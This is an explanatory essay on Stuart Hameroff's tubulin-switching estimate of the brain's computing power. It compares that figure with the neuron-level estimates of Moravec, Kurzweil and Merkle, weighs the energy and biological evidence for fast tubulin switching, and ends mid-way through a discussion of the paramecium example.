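# Stuart Hameroff's microtubule-based estimate of the brain's computing power and what it implies for AI timelines

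## How neuron-level estimates of the brain became AI forecasts

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, argues that the human brain performs about 10^27 operations per second. He bases this on a count of protein molecules that, on his theory, switch back and forth inside each brain cell. Other researchers made neuron-level estimates, mostly between 10^13 and 10^17, by counting brain cells and their connections or by scaling up from a well-understood piece of neural tissue. Two of them, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, used their estimates to forecast when computers would match people. If Hameroff is right, the hardware needed for that is much further off than they forecast.

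The unit "operation" has no fixed meaning in this debate. Some authors mean a signal crossing from one cell to the next, others mean a computer instruction, and Hameroff means one protein changing its state.

### Neurons, synapses and microtubules

The brain has roughly 100 billion (10^11) neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical impulses. When a neuron fires, an impulse runs along its axon, a long fibre, and passes to other neurons at junctions called synapses. A neuron has a thousand or more synapses. They can grow stronger or weaker, and most of the brain's memory seems to lie in those changes.

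Neurons, like other animal and plant cells, contain microtubules, which are hollow tubes 25 nanometres wide that help the cell keep its shape, divide and move material around. Thirteen columns of a protein called tubulin form the wall of each tube. Hameroff (1998) thinks microtubules also process information, though he acknowledges in *Quantum computation in brain microtubules* that biologists have traditionally regarded them as structural. A tubulin molecule can shift between at least two shapes, and he treats the two shapes as the 0 and 1 of a computer bit.

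Hameroff got the idea in medical school in the early 1970s, when he watched microtubules pull chromosomes apart in dividing cells. In *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'* (2014), he recalls asking his laboratory whether tubulin states might be bits, and getting "dumbstruck looks and rolling eyes". According to Singularity Weblog, his 1987 book *Ultimate Computing* ended with a vision of large microtubule arrays that would preserve downloaded human minds. His argument about computing power predates his partnership with the physicist Roger Penrose, whom he met in 1992, and doesn't require quantum physics. Orch OR, the quantum theory of consciousness for which he is now best known, came after that meeting. *Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014) reviews the theory at length.

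### Multiplying synapses by firing rates

There are two common routes to a neuron-level estimate. Kurzweil, an inventor and author, took the shorter one in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied the number of neurons by the connections each one has and by the calculations each connection performs in a second:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

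Ten years earlier, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle had made a similar calculation. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) assumed 10^15 synapses working at about 10 impulses per second, which gives 10^16. The two totals differ only by a factor of two, but Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil, each running at a twentieth of the speed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

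Merkle also checked his estimate with a method that does not depend on the synapse count. An impulse travels along an insulated axon in jumps of about a millimetre, and he calculated that each jump uses at least 5 × 10^-15 joules. The brain consumes about 25 watts, of which he allowed 10 for useful signalling. Ten watts can power at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. If a signal meets about one synapse per millimetre, which he inferred from how fast people recognise images, the brain can perform roughly 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second, a little below his first answer. This calculation limits signalling between neurons but does not directly limit events inside them that use less energy.

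The synapse count is also the method most open to Hameroff's objection. Multiplying the number of synapses by a firing rate assumes that nothing else in the neuron needs counting. In *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton*, Hameroff (2022) rejects this picture of the brain as a complex computer of simple neurons.

### Scaling up the retina

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked how much computing it would take to do the same job as neural tissue, rather than how many events occur in the tissue. He needed a part of the nervous system whose job was already clear, so he chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

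Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, sets out the steps. About a million fibres leave the retina for the brain. Each one reports on a small patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement there, and the whole retina processes about ten such million-point images per second. Robot vision programs need about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement in comparable video. So:

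100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is by his reckoning about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, is the shakiest. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness would be one thirty-thousandth of the brain's volume, so his factor of 100,000 is a round number. In his earlier book *Mind Children*, he scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004) explains that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The switch changed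 his estimate by a factor of ten. Scaling by volume also assumes that a cubic millimetre of cortex does about as much computation as one of retina, which he could not show. He elsewhere called the extrapolation risky.

Moravec did offer a cross-check from chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. Ordinary chess programs use about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess alone Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He may have been right, but nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain were ten times as powerful, Kasparov would have needed to apply only one three-hundredth of it, which seems no less plausible.

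Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second works out to 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do as a whole, regardless of what happens inside them.

This makes the retina method harder for Hameroff to attack than the synapse count. Retinal neurons also have microtubules. If their tubulins compute, the signals leaving the eye already reflect the results, and a robot can produce comparable signals with a billion instructions per second. To get from that figure to 10^27, Hameroff would have to show that the retina does vastly more than detect edges and movement, or that the rest of the brain uses its microtubules in a way the retina does not.

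Merkle tried both methods in his 1989 article. His version of the retina calculation gave 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second, with most of that spread coming from uncertainty about how many neurons the brain has. His synapse count was at least a hundred times higher. He saw no contradiction, because the operations in his retina calculation were additions, and a brain may well need many synaptic events to perform one addition. He settled on a range of 10^13 to 10^16. The research funder Open Philanthropy later named the two approaches the mechanistic method, which models the brain's parts, and the functional method, which estimates the computing power needed to match the work of a known part and scales it up to the whole brain.

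### From a figure to a date

A number of operations per second becomes a date once someone assumes how fast computers will improve. Moravec had been doing this since the 1970s, and his target rose as he went:

- In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in circuits and got about 10^12 per second. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years.
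- In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) he put existing computers a million times behind the brain and again thought that ten years could close the gap.
- In *Mind Children* he needed 10^13, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to supply it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.
- In 1998 he needed 10^14, and still expected it in a cheap machine before 2030.

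Between the last two entries, Moravec's target rose tenfold, which alone would have delayed his forecast by several years. Computers had improved faster than he had assumed, which offset the delay. Moravec plotted the computing power that $1,000 bought from 1900 onwards and found that its growth was accelerating. It doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. A rough calculation reproduces his forecast. He put the power available to an individual robotics program in 1998 at 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS takes between 17 and 18 doublings, and at 18 months per doubling that would happen in about 2024.

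The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target, but he insisted on the cheap machine because he saw no sense in tying up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person when millions of people were available.

Kurzweil's 1999 extrapolation was simpler. He wrote that in 1997, $2,000 bought specialised chips that performed about 2 billion connection calculations per second, and he expected that capacity to double every year. Twenty-three doublings would raise it to about 1.7 × 10^16 by 2020, close to his figure for the brain. He kept to this timetable for years. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he predicted that the hardware would be available for $1,000 in about twenty years, and in Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he again gave the date as 2020 but put the requirement at 10^16.

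These forecasts about computers become forecasts about artificial intelligence only if a machine that performs as many operations per second as the brain can also do what the brain does, given suitable software. Moravec stated a version of this premise in the abstract of his 1998 paper, where he wrote that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. As evidence, he argued that AI researchers had only about 1 MIPS to work with from 1960 to 1990, because budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper, and that the field largely stalled. Once the available power began to double every year, programs became able to read print, follow speech and steer vehicles across country.

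John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of the field, disagreed. He held that existing computers were already fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. The history cannot show which of them was right, because algorithms improved as computers got faster. Moravec himself describes a shift from hand-written rules to programs that learn from examples.

Both forecasters allowed for software to lag behind hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence in 2050, some twenty years after he expected the hardware. Kurzweil acknowledged in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) that very fast computers would not necessarily produce human intelligence, and he expected the missing software to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

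### The figure Hameroff argues against

Hameroff gives a blunter account in his 2014 memoir. He writes that AI and neural network researchers put the brain at 10^16 operations per second and claimed that a computer of that speed "would do whatever brains do", including producing consciousness. He names none of these researchers and leaves out the condition about software. The part about consciousness has some basis. Moravec ended his 1998 paper by predicting that once machines could converse as intelligently as any human on any subject, the presence of minds in them would be self-evident. But he based his dates on performance, and the retina calculation does not address conscious experience.

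Hameroff has also changed the neuron-level figure. In 1998 he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^3 synapses per neuron and 10^3 switches per second to get 10^17, and referred readers to "Moravec 1987". In 2014 he used 100 switches per second, which lowered the total to 10^16. In a podcast interview, *133. Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, he used the 1998 inputs of 1,000 synapses and 1,000 firings per second but gave the total as about 10^15. With 10^11 neurons, those inputs give 10^17, so he seems to have misremembered the product.

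The citation of Moravec does not support Hameroff's figure for neurons. Hameroff's reference list identifies "Moravec 1987" as *Mind Children*, which Harvard University Press published in 1988 and which estimates 10^13 operations per second. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, repeats that estimate and cites the book, and his 2004 account agrees. Moravec also did not derive the estimate by counting synapses. Hameroff wrote "see, for example", so he may have meant only to point to a well-known neuron-level estimate, but a reader who followed the reference would find a number ten thousand times smaller than the one he gave. The error made his case look weaker than it needed to, because a lower figure for neurons makes the tubulins' estimated contribution larger.

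| Baseline | Method | Operations per second | Hameroff's 10^27 is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, *Mind Children* | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10^13 | 10^14 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | 10^13 |
| Hameroff, podcast | Synapse count, total as he gave it | 10^15 | 10^12 |
| Hameroff, 2014 | Synapse count at 100 per second | 10^16 | 10^11 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Synapse count at 200 per second | 2 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^10 |
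| Hameroff, 1998 | Synapse count at 1,000 per second | 10^17 | 10^10 |

Hameroff's estimate exceeds the neuron-level figure by a factor of ten billion or a hundred trillion, depending on the row. Those two factors differ by a factor of ten thousand, or a little over 13 doublings of computer power. The choice of baseline alone can thus move the date by about 13 years if computer power doubles every year, or by about 27 if it doubles every two years. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil lowered his own estimate for the brain to 10^14, matching Moravec's 1998 figure.

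## Counting tubulin switches: how Hameroff reaches 10^27 operations per second

Hameroff also gets his estimate by multiplying, but he counts tubulins instead of synapses:

tubulins per neuron × switches per second × neurons in the brain = operations per second.

Hameroff has used the same formula for decades but changed the numbers he puts into it, and his reported totals range from 10^25 to 10^28.

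### The versions of the count

In 1998 Hameroff assumed 10^7 tubulins per neuron, a figure from a 1994 paper by Yu and Baas, and supposed that each one switches every nanosecond, or 10^9 times per second. A single neuron would then perform 10^16 operations per second, as many as Merkle estimated for the whole brain by counting synapses. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 10^27 operations per second for the brain.

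Other totals come from Hameroff's talks. The New Atlantis (2009), in its live coverage of that year's Singularity Summit, reported 10^25. Its reporter thought all such numbers ridiculous, because one computer may need thousands of steps for what another does in one. A blogger who watched Hameroff speak at Google noted 10^28 in *A New Marriage of Brain and Computer*. Neither account gives the inputs behind its total.

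On the Skeptiko podcast episode *133. Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, Hameroff used 10^8 tubulins, each switching 10^7 times per second, to estimate 10^26 operations per second for the brain. The episode must predate January 2014, when the show released *237. Dr. Patricia Churchland Sandbagged by Near-Death Experience Questions*. In their 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose used 10^9 tubulins and the same switching rate (10 megahertz) and got 10^27.

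Between 1998 and 2014, the estimated tubulin count rose a hundredfold and the switching rate fell a hundredfold, so the total did not change. A plausible reason for the slower rate is that by 2014 a group in Japan had reported electrical resonances in microtubules near 10 megahertz, which Hameroff and Penrose rely on heavily. They give no reference for the higher tubulin count, saying only that microtubules are particularly prevalent in neurons. That does not explain the rise, because the 1998 paper's count of 10^7 was also for a brain neuron.

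Either count could be right, depending on the size of the neuron. Each tubulin is about 8 nanometres long, so the 13 columns in a micrometre of microtubule contain about 1,600 of them. Ten million tubulins would make 6 millimetres of microtubule, and a billion would make 60 centimetres. Dozens of microtubules can run side by side along a nerve fibre, so their combined length can be much greater than the fibre's. Hameroff's 2014 memoir adds to the confusion by placing the billion-tubulin calculation before he met Penrose.

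A second calculation in the 1998 and 2014 papers has the same pattern. According to Orch OR, a conscious moment lasting 25 milliseconds requires about 2 × 10^10 tubulins to act together. In 1998 Hameroff assumed that 10% of the 10^7 tubulins in a neuron take part. In 2014 he and Penrose assumed 0.1% of 10^9, by analogy with superconductors. Both assumptions give a million tubulins per neuron, so both papers arrive at 20,000 neurons.

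These changes show how loose the inputs are, though they don't prove that Hameroff adjusted one number to protect the result. The old tubulin count with the new rate gives 10^25 operations per second, which happens to match the report from the Singularity Summit, and the new count with the old rate gives 10^29.

### Tuszynski's 10^28

Jack Tuszynski, a physicist at the University of Alberta who has worked with Hameroff, made a similar calculation but allowed each tubulin more than two states. Tuszynski (2006) called it a back-of-the-envelope computation. A tubulin molecule has two joined halves, each with a tail that can stand up or lie flat, giving four combinations. He also counted four states for electrons hopping inside the molecule and two for GTP, a fuel molecule that tubulin carries, for a total of 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. A medium-sized microtubule has 1,250 rings of 13 tubulins, or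 16,250 tubulins in all.

From this Tuszynski got about 100 kilobytes per microtubule and one gigabyte per neuron. He assumed 10^10 neurons, a tenth of the usual estimate, which gives 10^19 bytes for the brain. If the states change every nanosecond, that gives 10^28 per second. He labelled this "flops" and described it as conservative.

It is not conservative. Multiplying 32 by 16,250 gives 520,000, which would be 65 kilobytes if every state were a bit, and his rounded 100 presumably comes from this. But a molecule with 32 possible states stores five bits, so the microtubule would hold about 81,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. It is also wrong to call these floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, such as multiplying two long decimals, requires an ordinary chip to switch thousands of bits, whereas Tuszynski counted each changing byte as one operation.

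His inputs can also go into Hameroff's formula. A gigabyte per neuron at 100 kilobytes per microtubule means 10,000 microtubules per neuron, or about 1.6 × 10^8 tubulins. If each tubulin switches 10^9 times per second and the brain has 10^10 neurons, the total is 1.6 × 10^27 operations per second. This is close to Hameroff's figure, but it is hardly independent support, because both men assumed that tubulins switch every nanosecond.

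| Version | Tubulins per neuron | Switches per second | Neurons | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hameroff, 1998 | 10^7 | 10^9 | 10^11 | 10^27 |
| Tuszynski, 2006 | 1.6 × 10^8 (implied) | 10^9 | 10^10 | 10^28 as he gave it; 1.6 × 10^27 in tubulin switches |
| Singularity Summit talk, 2009 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 10^25 |
| Google talk | not reported | not reported | not reported | 10^28 |
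| Skeptiko podcast, before 2014 | 10^8 | 10^7 | 10^11 | 10^26 |
| Hameroff and Penrose, 2014 | 10^9 | 10^7 | 10^11 | 10^27 |

### Tubulins as cells in an automaton

Hameroff's model includes a rule for how tubulins affect one another and a clock that sets the pace, because proteins that switched states at random would not compute anything.

The rule comes from a microtubule automaton that Steen Rasmussen, Hameroff and others published in 1990. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together at each tick, according to the states of their neighbours. In this one the cells are tubulins. Each has six neighbours in the wall of the tube and two possible states, which depend on where a pair of electrons sits inside it. At each tick the program adds up the electrical forces from the neighbours:

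f = (e² / 4πε) × Σ (yᵢ / rᵢ³)

Here e is the charge of an electron, ε measures how much the protein weakens electric forces, and yᵢ and rᵢ are distances between the tubulin and its neighbour i. The net force determines the tubulin's next state. When Rasmussen's group ran the model, patterns of states travelled along the tube, collided and produced new patterns. Hameroff says the patterns could also learn.

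The clock rate comes from the physicist Herbert Fröhlich, who proposed in 1968 that regions with unevenly distributed charge in many proteins would oscillate in unison if supplied with enough energy. He had mainly membrane proteins in mind until Hameroff persuaded him in 1986 that microtubules were good candidates too. The predicted oscillations were in the gigahertz range, so each cycle would last about a nanosecond.

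The simulation could not test this clock rate, because an automaton produces the same patterns however long each tick lasts. The programmers took the nanosecond tick from Fröhlich's theory. The 1998 paper describes each step in its picture of the automaton as one nanosecond, but in 2014 Hameroff and Penrose captioned a similar picture with a rate of 10 megahertz, which is a hundred times slower.

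This model uses only classical physics, so the count does not depend on Orch OR. In 1998 Hameroff derived 10^27 from automata in what he called "classical computing" mode, and added that even so large an increase would not by itself explain consciousness. On Skeptiko he stressed that he had reached his figure before bringing in anything quantum. The count would not be affected if critics of Orch OR are right that a warm brain would destroy delicate quantum states. It does require tubulins to switch millions of times per second and to influence their neighbours when they switch.

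### Evidence for fast switching

In 1998 Hameroff inferred that tubulin could switch every nanosecond, mostly from the general fact that proteins change shape on timescales from a nanosecond down to ten picoseconds. But a protein can change shape that fast without moving between two stable states that could serve as a 0 and a 1.

The 2014 review relies on more direct work by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group at the National Institute for Materials Science in Tsukuba. The group applied alternating current to single microtubules, which are normally very good insulators, and found that they conducted far better at certain frequencies. These resonances were in the kilohertz, megahertz and gigahertz ranges, with a prominent one at 8.9 megahertz. A whole microtubule also conducted better than a single tubulin, which Hameroff and Penrose interpret as a sign that the tubulins cooperate.

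If these measurements are right, microtubules respond to particular frequencies when an experimenter drives them from outside. This does not show that tubulins in a living neuron switch at those frequencies unaided, or that the state of one sets the state of the next. The resonances also barely narrow down the switching rate. With a billion tubulins per neuron, the 10-kilohertz resonance that the review mentions would give a total of 10^24 operations per second for the brain, and one at a gigahertz would give 10^29.

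Fröhlich's mechanism has fared worse. Jeffrey Reimers, Laura McKemmish and three other chemists and physicists modelled it and replied to the 2014 review in the same journal. *The revised Penrose–Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal* (2013) describes the quantum form of Fröhlich's effect as predicted but unobserved. The group also found that even its classical effects would become significant only if parts of the system were hotter than 500 kelvin, well above the boiling point of water. Hameroff and Penrose answer that measured resonances supersede such models. But a resonance can arise without Fröhlich's mechanism, and without that mechanism the automaton needs another clock.

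More recent experiments have studied how microtubules interact with light. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs and emits ultraviolet light. *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures* (2023) predicted that the many tryptophans in a microtubule can share a single absorbed photon and release it faster than one molecule could alone, an effect called superradiance. The measurements showed a higher fluorescence yield, as the prediction implies.

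*Morphological computational capacity of Physarum polycephalum* (2025) derives a count of operations from superradiance. It takes the shortest time τ in which a bundle of protein filaments can release a shared photon and treats 1/τ as the maximum number of operations the bundle can perform per second. The organism is a slime mould, and the filaments are made of actin, a different protein from tubulin. The result is also only an upper limit on how fast such a system could work, and a cell would still need a supply of ultraviolet photons and some way of using them to compute. Fluorescence does not show that a tubulin holds a 0 or a 1 from one tick to the next.

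### From a switch to a useful operation

Even if tubulins do switch ten million times per second, Hameroff's formula would give only the number of switches, and how many of them contribute to anything the brain does would remain an open question. The same formula gives absurd results elsewhere. A glass of water does no useful computation, but it holds about 8 × 10^24 molecules, each of which changes its orientation roughly every ten picoseconds. The formula therefore gives nearly 10^36 changes of state per second for the water, about a billion times Hameroff's figure for the brain.

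For tubulin switches to count as the brain's computation, signals from other neurons must affect them, and they must affect what the neuron does. Hameroff and Penrose propose mechanisms for both. They suggest that the enzyme CaMKII, which becomes active when calcium enters at a synapse, attaches phosphate groups to tubulins. Its six arms match the spacing of tubulins in the microtubule wall, so it might write six bits at a time. The tubulin states might in turn influence when the neuron fires, or guide the motor proteins that carry material along microtubules to the synapses.

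These proposals are reasonable as biology, but the processes involved are slow. Kinesin, one of the motor proteins, takes about a hundred steps per second. At 10 megahertz, each tubulin would switch 100,000 times during one step. A neuron that fires 100 times per second would have 10^14 tubulin switches between impulses. Slow output does not rule out fast computation inside, since a chess computer also does many calculations before each move. But because the output is so much slower than the switching, Hameroff needs evidence that it would change if most of the switching stopped.

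The review offers one observation in this direction, from Naundorf and colleagues, who found that the voltage at which cortical neurons fire in awake animals varies from one impulse to the next more than the standard model of the neuron predicts. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that microtubules cause the variation. The recordings do not identify the cause, and a varying threshold is far from enough to show 10^16 operations per second.

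### The energy bill

Switching also takes energy. In *Revisiting the microtubule based quantum models of mind*, Danko Georgiev examined the older version of the model, in which a tubulin bends to change its state. He wrote that the bent and straight shapes differ in energy by about 0.4 electronvolts. That is some 15 times the typical thermal energy at body temperature, so tubulins would rarely bend on their own.

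GTP releases about the right amount of energy when it splits, but Georgiev argues that it cannot power computation in the brain's stable microtubules. Each tubulin holds two GTP molecules. Loops of protein lock one in place, intact. The other splits soon after the tubulin joins the microtubule, and what remains of it cannot leave to make room for a fresh one. Only the tubulins at the tip may still have usable GTP, and if it splits, the microtubule falls apart. Even with a fuel supply, 10^27 bends per second at 0.4 electronvolts each would take 64 megawatts, unless the tubulins recovered the energy when they straightened.

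McKemmish, Reimers and their co-authors had raised a similar objection in 2009, and Hameroff and Penrose conceded the point. They agree that driving the oscillations with GTP and shape changes would take too much energy and produce too much heat. They now say that a tubulin need not change shape much. Its state could depend on the position of its electron clouds or the magnetic orientation of its electrons, while the much heavier atomic nuclei move by only about their own diameter.

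That removes the cost of bending, but there is a minimum cost that applies to any kind of bit. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so:

20 watts ÷ (3 × 10^-21 joules) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second.

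If each of Hameroff's 10^27 operations per second erased a bit, the brain would need about 3 megawatts, or 150,000 times the power it has. By the 2014 tubulin count, a brain that spent all its energy on tubulins could erase a bit in each one about 70 times per second, whereas Hameroff assumes that each one switches ten million times per second.

Estimates based on the energy of real biochemical events are lower still. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) estimates 10^19 operations per second for the brain by counting neurotransmitter binding events at synapses, at about half an electronvolt each. It gives 10^20 to 10^22 for all the cellular processes in a human body. To reach Hameroff's figure, tubulin switches would have to use far less energy than these events, and far less even than the Landauer limit allows for erasing a bit.

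The move from shapes to electrons therefore does not by itself justify the figure. Reimers and colleagues also point out that the electron-cloud dipoles are momentary fluctuations rather than lasting states. They were objecting to the use of these dipoles as quantum bits, but an ordinary bit also has to keep its value until the next operation. Hameroff would have to identify an arrangement of electrons or spins that lasts for a ten-millionth of a second at body temperature and that neighbouring tubulins can reliably set.

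He would also have to show that the switching is almost entirely reversible. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that could always recover its previous state from its present one could in principle use less energy per operation. The 1990 automaton is not obviously reversible. Its rule reduces 64 possible arrangements of six neighbours to one of two outcomes, and such rules usually turn different patterns into the same one, losing the information about which came first. Some automata with rules of this sort are nevertheless reversible as a whole, and a proof that this one is would help Hameroff's case. Real tubulins would then have to follow the rule with very few errors, because correcting an error also erases information. On 20 watts, no more than one operation in 150,000 could erase a bit, even if the brain used no energy to fire its neurons.

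## The paramecium example: what a cell without synapses shows

Hameroff's best-known example of computing without synapses is the paramecium, a single-celled pond organism 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres long that swims by beating several thousand cilia, the short hairs on its surface. In 1998, after calculating that tubulins give a cell 10^16 operations per second, he wrote that this capacity "could account for" how a paramecium swims, avoids obstacles and finds food and mates. By 2014 he had added learning to the list, and he stated outright that paramecia do these things using their microtubules. In 2022 he added the slime mould Physarum and credited the cytoskeleton, the internal scaffolding that includes microtubules.

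He also cites Charles Sherrington, the physiologist who named the synapse. In 1951 Sherrington wrote of single-celled organisms that "of nerve there is no trace, but perhaps the cyto-skeleton might serve". Hameroff believes this was the first reference to information processing in the cytoskeleton. Sherrington was guessing, and most of the research on electrical signals in paramecia came later, from the 1960s to the 1980s.

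Hameroff turned the example into a challenge to AI researchers who based their estimates on neurons: "Simulate a paramecium before worrying about a brain!" He says it made him unpopular with them.

### From a swimming cell to 10^16 operations

Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. A paramecium has to process information to behave as it does.
2. It has no synapses, so something else in the cell does the processing.
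3. That something is its microtubules.
4. Neurons have microtubules too, so each neuron has a similar capacity, about 10^16 operations per second.

The first two steps are sound, and they are evidence against treating a cell as one simple switch. The synapse-counting method that Merkle and Kurzweil used would give a paramecium zero computing power, which can't be right for an animal-like cell that finds its own food.

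A paramecium's lack of synapses is no evidence that it uses microtubules to process information, because a cell also has an electrically active membrane, thousands of kinds of enzyme, and genes that it can turn on and off. Bacteria can do a lot with these. The News International's *Bacteria can remember without brain, new study finds* (2026) describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon and Georgia Tech on the gut bacterium E. coli. Bacteria that had lived through alternating periods of plentiful and scarce food adapted to new food far faster than bacteria from a stable environment, even when both groups faced identical conditions. According to Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain*, such memories last across generations. E. coli has no microtubules, only a distant relative of tubulin that helps it divide. Paramecia do more than bacteria and might use microtubules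 to do it.

The example also doesn't support Hameroff's estimate, because watching a paramecium swim doesn't test the tubulin count or the switching rate behind it. A paramecium is only loosely comparable to a neuron. It has to feed, flee and mate as a single cell, whereas a neuron lives among billions of others and could use its microtubules mainly for support and transport.

### How the membrane steers the cell

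Biologists have a detailed rival explanation for much of this behaviour. Brette (2021), in *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”*, reviews more than a century of work on it. Most of a paramecium's navigation relies on one manoeuvre, the avoiding reaction:

1. The front of the cell touches an obstacle. Channels in the membrane open and let in calcium, which makes the voltage inside the cell less negative.
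2. The change in voltage opens other calcium channels in the cilia. More calcium flows in, producing an electrical impulse like a neuron's.
3. When the calcium concentration in the cilia passes about one micromolar, roughly ten times its resting level, the cilia reverse their stroke and the cell swims backward.
4. The calcium channels close within milliseconds, potassium flows out to restore the voltage, and the cell removes the extra calcium.
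5. The cilia return to their normal stroke, but not all at once. The uneven beating turns the cell, and it swims off in a new direction.

A touch at the rear opens potassium channels instead. The voltage becomes more negative and the cell swims forward faster.

The avoiding reaction allows a kind of trial and error. Weak acid attracts paramecia in this way: a cell that swims into a drop keeps swimming normally but reverses whenever it reaches the edge, so it stays inside. Paramecia also attract one another, because they give off carbon dioxide, which is acidic in water. Brette attributes this rich behaviour to the interaction between a fairly simple cell and its surroundings. He points out that a paramecium is electrically much simpler than a single cortical pyramidal neuron.

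Experiments support the central role of calcium. When researchers make the membrane leaky with detergent and raise the calcium level around the cilia, the cilia reverse their stroke. Releasing calcium inside the cilia of one region reverses the stroke there. Mutants called pawns, after the chess piece, lack working calcium channels in their cilia and cannot swim backward. In one experiment that Brette describes, researchers touched the front of a mutant with defective ciliary channels, and only the cilia at the point of contact reversed. This mutant's cilia could still respond to calcium, but it lacked the electrical impulse that normally spreads the response over the whole cell, and its microtubules did not make up for the loss.

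### Cilia are made of microtubules

Damaging a paramecium's microtubules and seeing whether it still behaves intelligently would not settle whether they compute, because the cell also needs them to swim. Every cilium has a core of nine pairs of microtubules around a central pair, and motor proteins bend the cilium by sliding the pairs past one another. Damage to the microtubules will therefore impair swimming, and with it the ability to avoid obstacles, whether or not they compute.

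Stripping off the cilia also removes the voltage-controlled calcium channels, so it does not isolate the effect either. A stripped paramecium still responds electrically when something presses on it, which shows that the cell can sense touch without cilia. OMCAN's *Neuroscience needs a revolution* summarizes Hameroff's position as the claim that single cells use their microtubules to sense as well as to navigate. The touch response poses a difficulty for that summary, though he could reply that the cell body still contains microtubules.

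He has better support from other species. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* cites evidence that the mechanics of the cytoskeleton help coordinate movement in Euplotes, which walks on leg-like bundles of cilia, and in Lacrymaria, which hunts with a long flexible neck. So the cytoskeleton can take part in control, as Sherrington guessed. But pushing and pulling between parts of a cell is far slower than tubulins switching ten million times per second, and it does not require any tubulin to store a bit.

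### How far the challenge has been met

*An electrophysiological and kinematic model of Paramecium, the “swimming neuron”* (Elices, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated paramecium that swims on its own. The researchers held live cells against a filter, inserted two electrodes into each and injected pulses of current. They used tiny particles in the water to see which way the cilia were beating. They fitted equations for the membrane currents and calcium level to recordings from 18 cells, then linked the calcium level to the cell's speed, its spin and the tilt of its axis of rotation. The model includes microtubules only implicitly, as part of the cilia that respond to calcium.

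The simulated cells swim in spirals and perform weak or strong avoiding reactions depending on the stimulus. In one test, the group released 100 cells around a disk that repelled them, and the share inside the disk fell from 19% to 7% in 20 seconds. With an attractive disk, the share rose from 15% to 45%. The cells also climbed a gradient and gathered in clusters when the group simulated the carbon dioxide that cells give off.

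The model covers swimming, avoiding obstacles and part of finding food, but not learning, feeding or mating. It represents every stimulus as a current, whatever the stimulus's physical nature. Elices and colleagues also left out the escape reaction and the tendency to swim upward, inferred the calcium level without measuring it, and chose a convenient formula for how calcium affects swimming. If Hameroff meant a simulation of everything a paramecium does, this model doesn't meet his challenge.

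For the dispute about computing power, though, the amount of computation the model needs matters more than its completeness. The model tracks perhaps a dozen quantities. If updating them takes a few hundred arithmetic operations and the program does so every tenth of a millisecond, one simulated paramecium needs a few million operations per second, about a billion times fewer than Hameroff's figure of 10^16. An arithmetic operation involves more than a single tubulin switch does, but even if each operation counted as ten thousand switches, the total would be over a hundred thousand times smaller than Hameroff's figure. Moravec's argument about the retina has the same form. If a program can reproduce a behaviour with little computation, that behaviour is not evidence of a vast hidden capacity. The abilities missing from the model might need much more computation, and learning is the most relevant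 of them to brains.

### Can a single cell learn?

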